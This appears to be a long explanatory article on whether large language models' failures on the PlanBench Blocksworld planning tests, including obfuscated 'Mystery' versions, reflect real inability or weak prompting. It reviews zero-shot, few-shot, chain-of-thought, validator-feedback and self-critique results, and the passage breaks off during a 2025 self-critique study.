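# Language model planning failures that survived prompt engineering, and what they show about ability

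## What do these planning tests measure, and why might a failure be the prompt's fault?

Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. By 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successors could answer questions, write code and do some arithmetic, but researchers disagreed sharply over how much reasoning lay behind the results. Planning tests became one of the main ways to investigate this. In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. The field has had exact definitions, standard problems and programs that solve them for decades, so a tester can generate hundreds of new problems and have a computer mark the answers.

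Much of the evidence comes from a group around Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University. From 2022 to 2024, the group gave small planning problems to a series of models, using a range of prompts (the text that a user gives a model to continue or answer). Most models failed most of the problems, and failed nearly all of them when the testers replaced familiar words with unfamiliar ones. The group read this as evidence that such models cannot plan. Defenders of the models could reply, using an argument from an earlier dispute about GPT-3, that a failure may show only that somebody wrote the wrong prompt.

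### Classical planning problems

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can be performed, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The full state is always known, and no outcome depends on chance.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, the Arizona group's benchmark and the main test in this dispute, write such a problem as P = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain (the possible facts and actions), I the initial state and G the goal. If s is the set of facts that hold now, an action a is legal when all its preconditions are in s, and it leads to the new state

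s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, the old facts minus those the action deletes, plus those it adds. A plan is correct if every action is legal when its turn comes and the last state contains every fact in G.

The standard notation for all this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In Blocksworld, a domain in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks, the action of putting a block on the table looks like this:

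```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (holding ?x)
  :effect (and (ontable ?x) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x))))
```

Here ?x stands for any block. The hand can put a block down only while holding it. Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top of it ("clear"), the hand is empty, and "holding" is no longer true. Blocksworld has three more actions. Pick-up lifts a clear block from the table, unstack lifts a clear block off another block, and stack puts the held block on top of a clear one.

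### One problem, checked step by step

In one three-block problem, C sits on A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

| Step | Action | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | – | C on A; A and B on table; B and C clear; hand empty |
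| 1 | unstack C from A | C on A; C clear; hand empty | holding C; A and B on table; A and B clear |
| 2 | put down C | holding C | A, B and C on table; all clear; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up B | B clear; B on table; hand empty | holding B; A and C on table; A and C clear |
| 4 | stack B on C | holding B; C clear | B on C; A and C on table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick up A | A clear; A on table; hand empty | holding A; B on C; C on table; B clear |
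| 6 | stack A on B | holding A; B clear | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

A validator, usually a program named VAL, checks a plan the same way the table does. It checks each action's preconditions against the current state, updates the state, and compares the final state with the goal. Suppose a model tries to achieve "A on B" first instead. It takes C off A, puts C down, picks up A and stacks it on B, all of which is legal. But the next action, picking up B to put it on C, fails because A is on B. The validator stops there and reports the missing fact, "B clear". Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly. A planner that takes the shortest route to either half of the goal must undo that half to achieve the other.

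### The same problem in other words

Obfuscated Blocksworld keeps this structure but replaces the names. In PlanBench it is called Mystery Blocksworld and has a deceptive version, which uses misleading English words, and a randomized version, which uses random strings. The benchmark's companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), lists both vocabularies in an appendix.

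| Blocksworld | Deceptive | Randomized |
|---|---|---|
| pick up | attack | 1jpkithdyjmlikck |
| put down | succumb | 9big8ruzarkkquyu |
| stack | overcome | 2ijg9q8swj2shjel |
| unstack | feast | xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr |
| clear | province | aqcjuuehivl8auwt |
| on table | planet | 51nbwlachmfartjn |
| hand empty | harmony | 3covmuy4yrjthijd |
| holding | pain | gk5asm3f7u1fekpj |
| on | craves | 4dmf1cmtyxgsp94g |

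In the deceptive version the three-block problem starts from these facts: object c craves object a, planet object a, planet object b, province object b, province object c, harmony. The goal is that object a craves object b and object b craves object c. The solution is to feast c from a, succumb c, attack b, overcome b from c, attack a, and overcome a from b. With random strings the same six actions read:

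```
xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr object c from object a
9big8ruzarkkquyu object c
1jpkithdyjmlikck object b
2ijg9q8swj2shjel object b from object c
1jpkithdyjmlikck object a
2ijg9q8swj2shjel object a from object b
```

Renaming makes no difference to a symbolic planner, a program that searches through states for a path to the goal, because the planner only checks whether symbols match. If "clear" becomes "province" everywhere, the same actions stay legal and lead to the same states under different labels. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran the planner Fast Downward on the plain, deceptive and randomized sets. In each set, it solved all 600 problems, in an average of 0.265 seconds per problem. Drew McDermott had used the same method in 1998, when he put obfuscated domains into the International Planning Competition to test whether the competing planners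 worked without knowledge of a particular domain.

Names are part of a language model's input, and people disagree about whether a good reasoner should be unaffected by them. But PlanBench's plain and deceptive English prompts differ in more than names. The plain prompt explains the rules in ordinary prose, including what it means for a block to be clear. The deceptive prompt lists, for each action, which facts must be true beforehand and which become true or false. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of vocabulary with the effect of style. The PDDL prompts allow a cleaner comparison because only the names change, and GPT-4's score without a solved example still fell from 106 problems to 3.

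The misleading words can also cause a failure unrelated to planning. When Valmeekam and colleagues sent the deceptive problems to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, they got no plans back. A safety filter had flagged the exchange as possibly dangerous content, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain". They left the model out of that comparison rather than scoring it as zero.

### How PlanBench works

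PlanBench contains eight test cases, and only two of them involve writing a plan from scratch. In plan generation, any plan that works is correct, while cost-optimal planning requires the plan with the lowest total cost. The other six are simpler tasks that a competent planner ought to manage: judging whether a given plan is valid and identifying the fault if it is not, predicting the state after a series of actions, recognising a familiar goal in a different form, reusing part of an earlier plan, replanning after an unexpected change, and applying a general procedure from examples to a new case. Arguments about PlanBench scores are nearly always about plan generation.

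Valmeekam and colleagues started with two domains, Blocksworld and Logistics (trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages). With the obfuscated versions, the full set has about 26,250 prompts. The most relevant part here is a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks and taking between 2 and 16 steps to solve. A generator writes each problem in PDDL, and a translator puts it into English using sentence templates. The model answers with one action per line, and a program converts the answer back into PDDL for the validator. If that program can't find a plan in the answer, the answer counts as wrong. This scoring doesn't depend on a marker's leniency, but an answer in an odd format can score the same as a bad plan.

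The companion study tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the problems in both English and PDDL, each with and without a solved example. It took one answer per problem at temperature zero, which makes the model pick its most probable continuation. It also gave each of 50 people one plain English problem chosen at random from the 600, and 39 of them produced a valid plan. So the problems are easy for most people but not trivial. The study has no matching figure for people on the obfuscated versions.

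These tests measure something narrower than planning in the everyday sense. Valmeekam and colleagues divide planning into two parts: discovering which actions are available and what they do, and putting some of them in an order that works, without one step undoing another. A model that drafts a wedding schedule shows a good deal of the first skill, but a reader who finds the schedule plausible will usually not check whether the order works. In a classical planning problem, the prompt supplies all the actions, which leaves only the ordering to test. A model could therefore do badly on the test and still be useful for much of what people call planning.

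### Elicitation

Elicitation is getting a model to show an ability it may have, by any means. A zero-shot prompt gives only the rules and the problem. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples (a one-shot prompt has a single one), and a many-shot prompt adds dozens or hundreds. A chain-of-thought prompt asks for written intermediate steps or demonstrates them. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes the examples in such a prompt as triples of input, chain of thought and output, whereas ordinary few-shot examples have only input and output. In Valmeekam and colleagues' planning version, the solved example gives the whole state before and after every action and explains why the action is legal, much like the step-by-step table above. A tester can also ask the model to check and revise its own plan (self-critique), send it the validator's error messages (verifier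 feedback), draw many answers instead of one, or train the model further on solved problems (fine-tuning). Bohnet, Nova and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried many-shot prompts, chain-of-thought prompts and fine-tuning on planning tasks in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024).

With so many options, a model that fails under one might still succeed under another. The best-known statement of this point predates the planning tests. On 17 July 2020, when GPT-3 was new and few people had access to it, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reminded its users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means generating text with the model. Gwern was speaking from experience, having eventually found a prompt and settings that worked in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail.

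This elicitation asymmetry arises because a model can do a task if any prompt gets it to succeed. One success is therefore enough to show that it can, but showing that it can't would require every possible prompt to fail, and a tester tries only a handful.

The argument holds only if the success is real, meaning that the prompt didn't give the answer away and luck is an unlikely explanation. Planning problems are fairly hard to solve by luck. In the three-block example, a program that picked randomly among the legal actions at each step would find the six-action plan about once in 216 attempts (the six steps have 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 legal choices). A lucky guess is much more likely on a two-step problem.

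### The quarrel over GPT-3

The argument applies to a prominent case published five weeks after Gwern's post. In MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis used a set of failed examples to argue that GPT-3 had no real grasp of the world. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. One prompt described a thirsty person with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

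Marcus and Davis expected the objection that another wording would have worked, and supplied one themselves. When they recast the cranberry story as a question about mixtures, with "dangerous" and "safe" as the two options, GPT-3 correctly picked "safe". They replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will produce the right answer, and that an optimist who treats any success as proof of understanding is fooling himself. They could also have pointed out that random guessing between two options is right half the time.

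But Gwern's remark is about whether the model has the knowledge at all, while their reply is about whether anyone can rely on it. If a model gives the right answer under one wording in ten, both could be right.

The full record weakens the article as a measurement. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and had thrown out the ones it handled well without keeping count. They rightly call the totals "essentially meaningless". The list also shows how much an answer can depend on the model's settings. One prompt was about getting a dining table through a doorway too narrow for it. At temperature zero, GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half, and the article printed that answer.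 With the same prompt at Summers-Stay's preferred settings, it proposed taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

Attempts to defend GPT-3 also had selection problems. *is gpt 3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retried examples that Marcus had earlier used against GPT-2 and found that GPT-3 handled all of them well. The prompt presented the model as Stephen Hawking patiently answering silly questions. Because both the model and the framing had changed, the result cannot show which change mattered. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the article's failed prompts on a newer GPT-3 and got four right answers. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but not decline. They ran 80 of the old examples on the newer version and counted 40 successes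 (50 per cent), compared with 45 per cent in 2020. For example, the newer version got a sum about frogs on a log wrong (six, two leave, three join), although the older one had got it right.

Success with a clever prompt may also overstate a model's ability. Another LessWrong writer had reported that GPT-3 could often tell sensible questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that the model was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added three examples and an "I don't know" option to the prompt, and asked questions that were odd but meaningful. GPT-3 dismissed some of them as nonsense and answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. Davis judged that it did better than chance but not reliably, though his sample was very small.

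### A lower bound

The asymmetry got much better support than anecdotes in January 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They added written reasoning steps to the examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning the models, and scores on arithmetic problems rose by a large margin. On many tasks where larger models had done no better than smaller ones under ordinary prompts, performance now rose steeply with size. They concluded that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what large language models can do. Anyone who had tested the same models a year earlier and declared them incapable of such problems would have been wrong, because only the prompts had changed.

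That shows the gap between ordinary and good prompting can be large, but not how large it is for other tasks. On plain Blocksworld, a chain-of-thought prompt raised the number of problems GPT-4 solved only from 206 to 214. Among the critics, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote in 2024 that results on a fixed test set can only be an upper bound on performance. Both points can hold, because a score on 600 small, public problems may understate how well the model would do on them with a better prompt and overstate how well it would do on longer or newer ones.

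Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker produces on a given occasion, including slips and the effects of tiredness. A validator measures performance, but the claim "language models cannot plan" is about competence. We have a fair idea of what interferes with people's performance, and we can let a tired person sleep and then ask again. Nobody has a complete list of what interferes with a language model's performance, but it includes wording, examples, answer format, sampling settings and safety filters. Planning also may not be a single competence. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) fitted statistical models of underlying abilities to language models' answers on eight kinds of planning task and found evidence for two distinct abilities, so "it cannot plan" might be true of one and false of the other.

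## Which prompts were tried from 2022 to 2024, and what did each achieve?

From 2022 to September 2024, the Arizona group tested successive generations of models on the same 600 Blocksworld problems. It mostly used two prompts, one with a single solved example and one with none. The table shows how many problems each model solved, and "obfuscated" means the version with misleading English words. Valmeekam and colleagues published the results for GPT-3 through GPT-4 in their 2023 companion study and those for later models in their 2024 comparison. All of these models predate o1, so the scores are a historical record.

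| Model | Plain, one example | Plain, no example | Obfuscated, one example | Obfuscated, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | – | 0 | – |
| InstructGPT-3 | 41 | – | 14 | – |
| InstructGPT-3.5 | 54 | – | 4 | – |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 37 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 | 26 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 | 241 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 | 8 | 0 |
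| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 | 19 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 76 | 205 | 15 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 | 21 | 5 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 68 | 3 | 2 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 143 | blocked | blocked |

Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B had the best score on the plain problems, 62.6 per cent. No model reached 5 per cent (30 problems) on the obfuscated set. GPT-4, which the group had first tested in 2023, came closest with 26. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B each solved more than half of the plain problems with their better prompt but fewer than 26 of the obfuscated ones, so the improvement on plain problems did not carry over.

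GPT-4's wrong plans often left out actions the goal required. The companion study rechecked its Blocksworld plans under looser rules, in which any action is legal at any time and no action undoes anything. A plan then passes if it includes the actions that bring about the goal facts, in any order. About 39 per cent of all the plans still failed because they lacked a necessary action. Roughly a third were correct under the original rules, and about a quarter had the necessary actions but in an order that didn't work.

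GPT-4's plans for the obfuscated problems were further from correct. The group gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that repairs faulty plans. On plain problems, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from nothing. On obfuscated problems, it needed 16.1 steps with GPT-4's plan, so starting from the plan was no better than starting from nothing.

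GPT-4 also had trouble with PlanBench's simpler tasks. In one, Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a state and a legal series of actions and asked for the resulting state. It answered 191 of 600 correctly. In another, the prompt contained a solved problem and then the same problem with its goal facts in a different order. Copying the solution would have been enough, but GPT-4 got only 461 of 600 right, slightly fewer than the much weaker InstructGPT-3. The task didn't require searching for a plan, so an inability to search can't explain why GPT-4 failed nearly a quarter of the time. Whatever caused these failures may also have lowered its score on the main test.

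### Adding an example or changing the notation

On the plain problems, eight of the ten models in the 2024 comparison did better without a worked example. LLaMA 3 70B solved 76 problems with the example and 205 without it. Gemini 1 Pro fell from 68 to 3 without it, perhaps partly because it no longer had an example of the expected answer format. Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. GPT-4's scores of 206 and 210, for instance, come from single runs, and Valmeekam and colleagues noted that OpenAI's models do not give identical outputs even at temperature zero. On the obfuscated problems, however, every model that solved any of them solved more with an example.

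The example may have hurt because it shows a problem followed by a bare list of actions, and a model that imitates it will write a bare list too. The zero-shot prompt printed in the 2024 comparison also steers models towards a bare list, since it ends with "Just give the actions in the plan." Neither prompt encouraged models to reason in writing first, so the baseline scores measure how well these models planned when they were steered towards answering at once.

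Accuracy fell further when Valmeekam and colleagues took problems that InstructGPT-3 had solved and changed the example in the prompt. They took this as a sign that the model was matching patterns. The drop is also a reason to distrust any measurement that uses a single example.

Notation made a large difference on plain Blocksworld. Without an example, GPT-4 solved 210 problems in English and 106 in PDDL, and with an example it solved 206 and 75. GPT-3.5 solved 12 in PDDL with or without an example. On Logistics, the domain of trucks and aeroplanes, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 in each notation with an example. On the obfuscated problems, English was better with an example (26 solved against 17) and PDDL was slightly better without one (3 against 1). The group later reported the English results because they were generally higher.

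### Supplying the translation

If unfamiliar words were the only obstacle, a dictionary should remove it, so Valmeekam and colleagues added one to the prompt. After the usual obfuscated rules, they suggested that GPT-4 think of the objects as lettered blocks that one hand stacks on a table, and they translated every fact and action into ordinary Blocksworld terms. GPT-4 could work in those terms as long as it translated its answer back into the obfuscated ones.

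GPT-4's score rose only to 10 per cent. It solved about 35 per cent of the plain problems, so it should have scored about the same here if it had translated perfectly in both directions. Language models are generally good at translating between equivalent descriptions, so Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not combine operations that it could perform separately.

This is some of the best evidence the critics had, because it addresses the most obvious excuse for GPT-4's failure. But the result depends on how much GPT-4 was allowed to write. The standard zero-shot prompt for obfuscated problems, like the plain one, ends by asking for the actions only. If the group kept that line after the dictionary, GPT-4 had to translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back without writing down its intermediate work. A person doing this in their head would make mistakes too.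 A prompt that required GPT-4 to write out the translated problem, then a plan in block terms, and then the final answer would have distinguished a failure to plan from a failure to keep track of the intermediate steps.

### Written steps and majority votes

The state-tracking prompt, the planning version of chain of thought described earlier, gave GPT-4 an annotated example followed by a general explanation of what makes a plan correct. GPT-4 then had to annotate its own plan in the same way. It solved eight more problems on the plain set, a gain small enough to be chance. On the obfuscated set, its score rose from 26 to 54.

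Valmeekam and colleagues described the improvement as not significant. That is fair in practical terms, since 546 of the 600 problems remained unsolved, but the rise from 26 solved problems to 54 is too large to attribute to chance. Written steps helped most where the wording gave GPT-4 no clues. On the plain problems, it may already have been getting much of what it could from knowing how blocks behave. The method also depends on predicting states, which GPT-4 does poorly. If the model writes down a wrong state after the third action, every later step builds on the error.

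Another common technique, self-consistency, draws many answers to the same question and keeps the most frequent one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tried it with 15 answers from GPT-4 on each of 100 plain and 100 obfuscated problems. The plain score rose from 40 to 42, and the obfuscated score stayed at 4. Voting suits planning poorly because a Blocksworld problem usually has many valid plans, which split the vote, whereas correct attempts at an arithmetic problem converge on one answer.

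### Feedback from a validator

GPT-4 did far better when a validator checked its plans. In the companion study, the group took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each domain, ran its plans through the validator VAL, and sent back the errors for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the 50 plain problems, after an average of 3.7 rounds, as well as 35 of the 50 Logistics problems and 5 of the 50 obfuscated problems.

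The figures understate what GPT-4 with VAL's feedback could do on the full set, because they cover only problems GPT-4 had already failed. It had solved 34 per cent of the plain problems with the same one-shot prompt, so solving 82 per cent of the rest would bring the total to about 88 per cent. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found the same total on 100 new plain problems, of which GPT-4 solved 40 alone and 88 with VAL's feedback.

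Stechly and colleagues then tested what the feedback contributed. They varied its detail, from only saying that GPT-4's last answer was wrong to listing every error. In another condition, they gave no feedback and sent GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly, at a temperature of 1 so that its answers varied, until the validator accepted one or the attempts ran out.

| GPT-4, 100 problems of each kind | Plain | Obfuscated |
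|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40 | 4 |
| Told only that the plan was wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Told the first error | 87 | 8 |
| Told all errors | 83 | 6 |
| No feedback, up to 15 tries | 68 | 9 |
| No feedback, up to 25 tries | 72 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback made very little difference and that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. Their figures support this for the obfuscated problems but not for the plain ones. On the plain problems, feedback naming the first error raised GPT-4's score from 60 to 87, well above the 68 it reached through 15 blind attempts. The 2023 study found a smaller gap in the same direction, 37 of 50 against 43 of 50. GPT-4 could apparently use feedback that a particular block was not clear, but could do little with feedback that a particular object lacked "province".

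Repeated sampling gives a model more chances to succeed by luck. On the six-action problem described earlier, a program choosing randomly among the legal actions succeeds about once in 216 attempts, so it has an 11 per cent chance of succeeding within 25. GPT-4's success on 14 obfuscated problems within 25 tries is therefore weak evidence of planning. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4, which had to work out which actions were legal, but some of the test problems need only two actions and so are easier to solve by chance.

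The validator, VAL, determines when the process stops, so the score of 87 measures GPT-4 and VAL together. The group went on to recommend such pairings. The result is useful for elicitation because it shows that GPT-4 could repair most of its plain plans once it was told what was wrong with them, an ability that a single answer had not revealed.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Advocates of self-critique hoped that a model could do the validator's job itself, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Both self-critique studies tested this with the same loop. GPT-4 proposed a plan and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether the plan was valid and what was wrong with it. That criticism went into the next attempt. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds.

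The score rose from 40 to 55 on the plain problems. Both studies report these figures, but the 2024 paper extends the earlier work, so their agreement is not an independent replication. The score fell from 4 to 0 on the obfuscated problems. The 2024 paper also covered two other puzzles. GPT-4's score fell from 5 to 3 out of 100 in Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, and from 16 to 2 in graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours.

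A separate test of GPT-4 as a checker explains the split. Stechly and colleagues had it judge 500 proposed plans for the plain problems and 500 for the obfuscated ones. On the plain problems it wrongly rejected 24 of 155 valid plans and wrongly accepted 64 of 345 invalid ones, which is accurate enough for a loop to help. On the obfuscated problems it rejected 100 of the 103 valid plans, so GPT-4 could produce a correct plan, reject it, and run out of rounds on worse ones. Its accuracy on the obfuscated problems was 79.6 per cent, only slightly above the 79.4 per cent that a program rejecting every plan would have scored.

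In the 2023 study, GPT-4 approved 38 of 45 invalid plans on plain problems, a much higher rate than 64 in 345. But those 45 were the invalid plans left at the end of a loop that stops when GPT-4 approves a plan, so they were mostly ones it had approved. The 64 in 345 figure is a better estimate of the chance that GPT-4 will approve a given invalid plan.

The papers' summaries are more negative than these results. The 2024 abstract reports a "significant performance collapse" with self-critique, but on plain Blocksworld the technique added 15 points. Valmeekam and colleagues suggested that the extra attempts, rather than the criticism, may have caused the rise. The resampling figures don't show whether this is right, because in those tests the validator chose the winning plan. The studies do show that self-critique was far worse than VAL, and that it was useless where GPT-4 could not tell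 a good plan from a bad one.

### From general advice to a written procedure

In May 2024 Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati published *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, the group's most thorough test of prompting. Many researchers believed that a chain-of-thought prompt teaches a model a procedure, which it then applies to new problems. A model that has learned a procedure should be able to use it on problems larger than the examples, so the study varied the size of the problems and the generality of the reasoning in the prompt.

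| Prompt | Applies to | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | Any task | The instruction to think step by step |
| Progression proof | Any PDDL problem | Solved examples with the state before and after every action, as in the state-tracking prompt |
| Universal algorithm | Any Blocksworld problem | Solved examples that put every block on the table, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up |
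| Stacking | Problems that start with every block on the table and end in one stack | Solved examples of the building part only |
| Lexicographic stacking | Stacking problems whose goal follows alphabetical order | Solved examples of that one pattern |

The main comparison used 261 "table-to-stack" problems, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower. These are among the easiest Blocksworld problems, because no block starts with another on top of it and no step undoes another if the solver builds from the bottom up. The solver only has to put the goal facts in order. If the goal is A on B, B on C and C on D, it finds the bottom block, D, then puts C on D, B on C and A on B. With n blocks this takes 2(n − 1) actions, two for every block except the lowest.

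Without any help, GPT-4 solved 3.8 per cent of the problems, or about ten. It solved 51.3 per cent with the universal algorithm and 59.3 per cent with the stacking prompt. No other prompt change in the group's work had nearly as large an effect. The 3.8 per cent score therefore understated GPT-4's ability to build a tower out of loose blocks.

The critics argued that chain of thought gave meaningful improvements only when the prompt was extremely specific to the type of problem. Their own results fit this poorly. The universal algorithm covers every Blocksworld problem, including those that start with tangled stacks, yet it brought GPT-4 within eight percentage points of the prompt written for table-to-stack problems alone. With 261 problems, that gap could be chance. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did better with the universal algorithm, scoring 37.1 per cent against 24.5 per cent with the table-to-stack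 prompt. This wider gap is much harder to attribute to chance, and it is the reverse of what we would expect if prompts worked because they were narrow.

A weaker version of the critics' claim holds up. Both successful prompts contained a procedure for Blocksworld that a person had worked out beforehand. The state-tracking prompt, which explains what a correct plan is but not how to find one, had barely changed GPT-4's score on the plain PlanBench problems in 2023. So GPT-4 improved because it was given the method. In one sense, the person who wrote the prompt had already done the planning, and GPT-4 only had to follow the procedure. Someone who knows the method well enough to write such a prompt could also write a short program that never makes a mistake.

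The study also found that accuracy fell as the stacks grew larger than those in the solved examples. The examples had 2 or 3 blocks, while the test problems had 3 to 20. The critics took the decline as a sign that the models had not learned the stacking procedure, because it works for any number of blocks.

The averages suggest that GPT-4 did apply some of what the examples showed to larger problems. If the 261 problems were spread fairly evenly over the 18 sizes, only about one in eighteen had three blocks, so to reach 59 per cent GPT-4 must have solved many problems with far more blocks than any example. Even if it had solved every small problem and no large ones, it would have needed to solve problems with up to about 13 blocks.

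A decline with size is also what occasional slips would produce. If a model follows the right procedure but gets each action right only with probability p, it completes a stack of n blocks with probability

p^(2(n − 1)),

assuming that the slips are independent. At p = 0.97 this is 89 per cent for three blocks, 58 per cent for ten and 31 per cent for twenty. The average over all sizes from 3 to 20 is 55 per cent, which happens to lie between GPT-4's two scores. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 had learned the procedure. A sudden drop just beyond the size of the examples would count against it, and so would errors that follow a pattern, such as always putting the blocks in the order in which the goal mentions them. But a falling curve alone cannot distinguish a model that lacks the method from one that applies it unreliably.

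When judging the claim that a model cannot plan, it is important to distinguish inability from unreliable execution, which checking and repetition can correct. The distinction may not matter to someone who needs a tower of twenty blocks.

### What the group documented and what it left untried

By September 2024 the group had tried considerably more prompts than people assume when they blame the failures on the wrong prompt, but most of the effort went into one model.

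| Technique | Models | Plain | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solved example, English | All 14 in the opening table | Yes | Yes (Gemini 1.5 Pro blocked) |
| PDDL instead of English | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Dictionary back to Blocksworld | GPT-4 | Not needed | Yes |
| State-tracking prompt, 600 problems | GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| Self-consistency with 15 answers | GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| Self-critique | GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
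| Validator feedback and resampling | GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| Universal algorithm and stacking prompts | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus | Yes | No |

*Chain of Thoughtlessness* also tried self-consistency, sampling five answers at a temperature of 0.7. The group fine-tuned GPT-3 as well, which changes the model rather than the prompt.

The largest gap is in the bottom row. Writing out a procedure was the most effective prompt on the plain problems, but the group did not try it on the obfuscated ones, where the failures were worst. The procedure is easy to restate in the obfuscated names: feast and succumb until every object has "planet", then attack and overcome from the bottom up. If GPT-4 had followed it, the names alone could no longer have explained the failures. A failure to follow it would have given the critics a much stronger result than a low score with a bare example.

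The models with the best plain scores, LLaMA 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the least help. In the 2024 comparison, they received only the two standard prompts, with no dictionary, state tracking or feedback. The claim that "LLMs still can't plan" covered ten models, but most of the evidence that better prompting made little difference came from GPT-4.

The studies also rarely combined techniques. None reports using the dictionary with compulsory written steps, or with error messages translated into block terms. The standard obfuscated prompt had at most one solved example, and other researchers only later gave models dozens or hundreds. The studies did not try several wordings of each technique, so a poor result for "state tracking" shows only that one particular state-tracking prompt did poorly. Valmeekam and colleagues gave their GPT-4 checker no solved example and listed chain-of-thought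 prompting as future work.

Critics could reasonably ask when to stop trying new prompts. Stechly and colleagues complained about defenders who respond to every negative result by saying that no good prompt engineer would have asked the question that way. In practice, they wrote, a prompt counts as good when, "most importantly, the result is positive." If success is the only test of a good prompt, no failure can count against the model. Choosing the prompt on one set of problems and scoring it on another avoids this circularity, and PlanBench can generate as many new problems as needed.

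Such a search would not have been expensive. In the 2024 comparison, 100 problems cost $1.80 with GPT-4 and $0.44 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so trying one more short prompt on all 600 would have cost about $11 with GPT-4 or $3 with Claude. Prompts that call for long answers cost more to run, and somebody has to write them.

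## Did better prompts later get more out of the same generation of models?

By late 2025, researchers had used more elaborate prompts to raise the scores of 2024 models, by a great deal on plain Blocksworld and by less on the obfuscated version. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) is the most informative study. It used only model versions from October 2024, so newer models can't explain the improvement. Its technique was self-critique, which the Arizona group had tried earlier with GPT-4, finding that it helped a little on plain problems and not at all on obfuscated ones.

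### Planning, checking and revising

The main model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the loop had three stages:

1. Plan. The prompt gave Gemini the rules of the domain in PDDL, 16 solved problems and a new problem, and asked for a bare list of actions.
2. Critique. A second prompt gave Gemini the rules, the problem and its own plan. For each action, Gemini had to look up the preconditions, decide whether they held, and write out the state that followed. It then had to conclude that the plan was correct, that the plan was wrong, or that it did not reach the goal.
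3. Revise. If Gemini approved the plan, the loop stopped. Otherwise the plan and the critique went into the next planning prompt, with a request to explain the error and fix it. Gemini had up to ten rounds of this.

In one variant, Gemini wrote five critiques of each plan, and the majority verdict determined whether the plan was accepted. In another, the validator VAL replaced Gemini as the critic, which shows how well the loop would work with perfect checking. The table gives the percentage of 600 problems solved.

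| Model and problems | First plan | Self-critique | Self-critique with five votes | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, plain | 49.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
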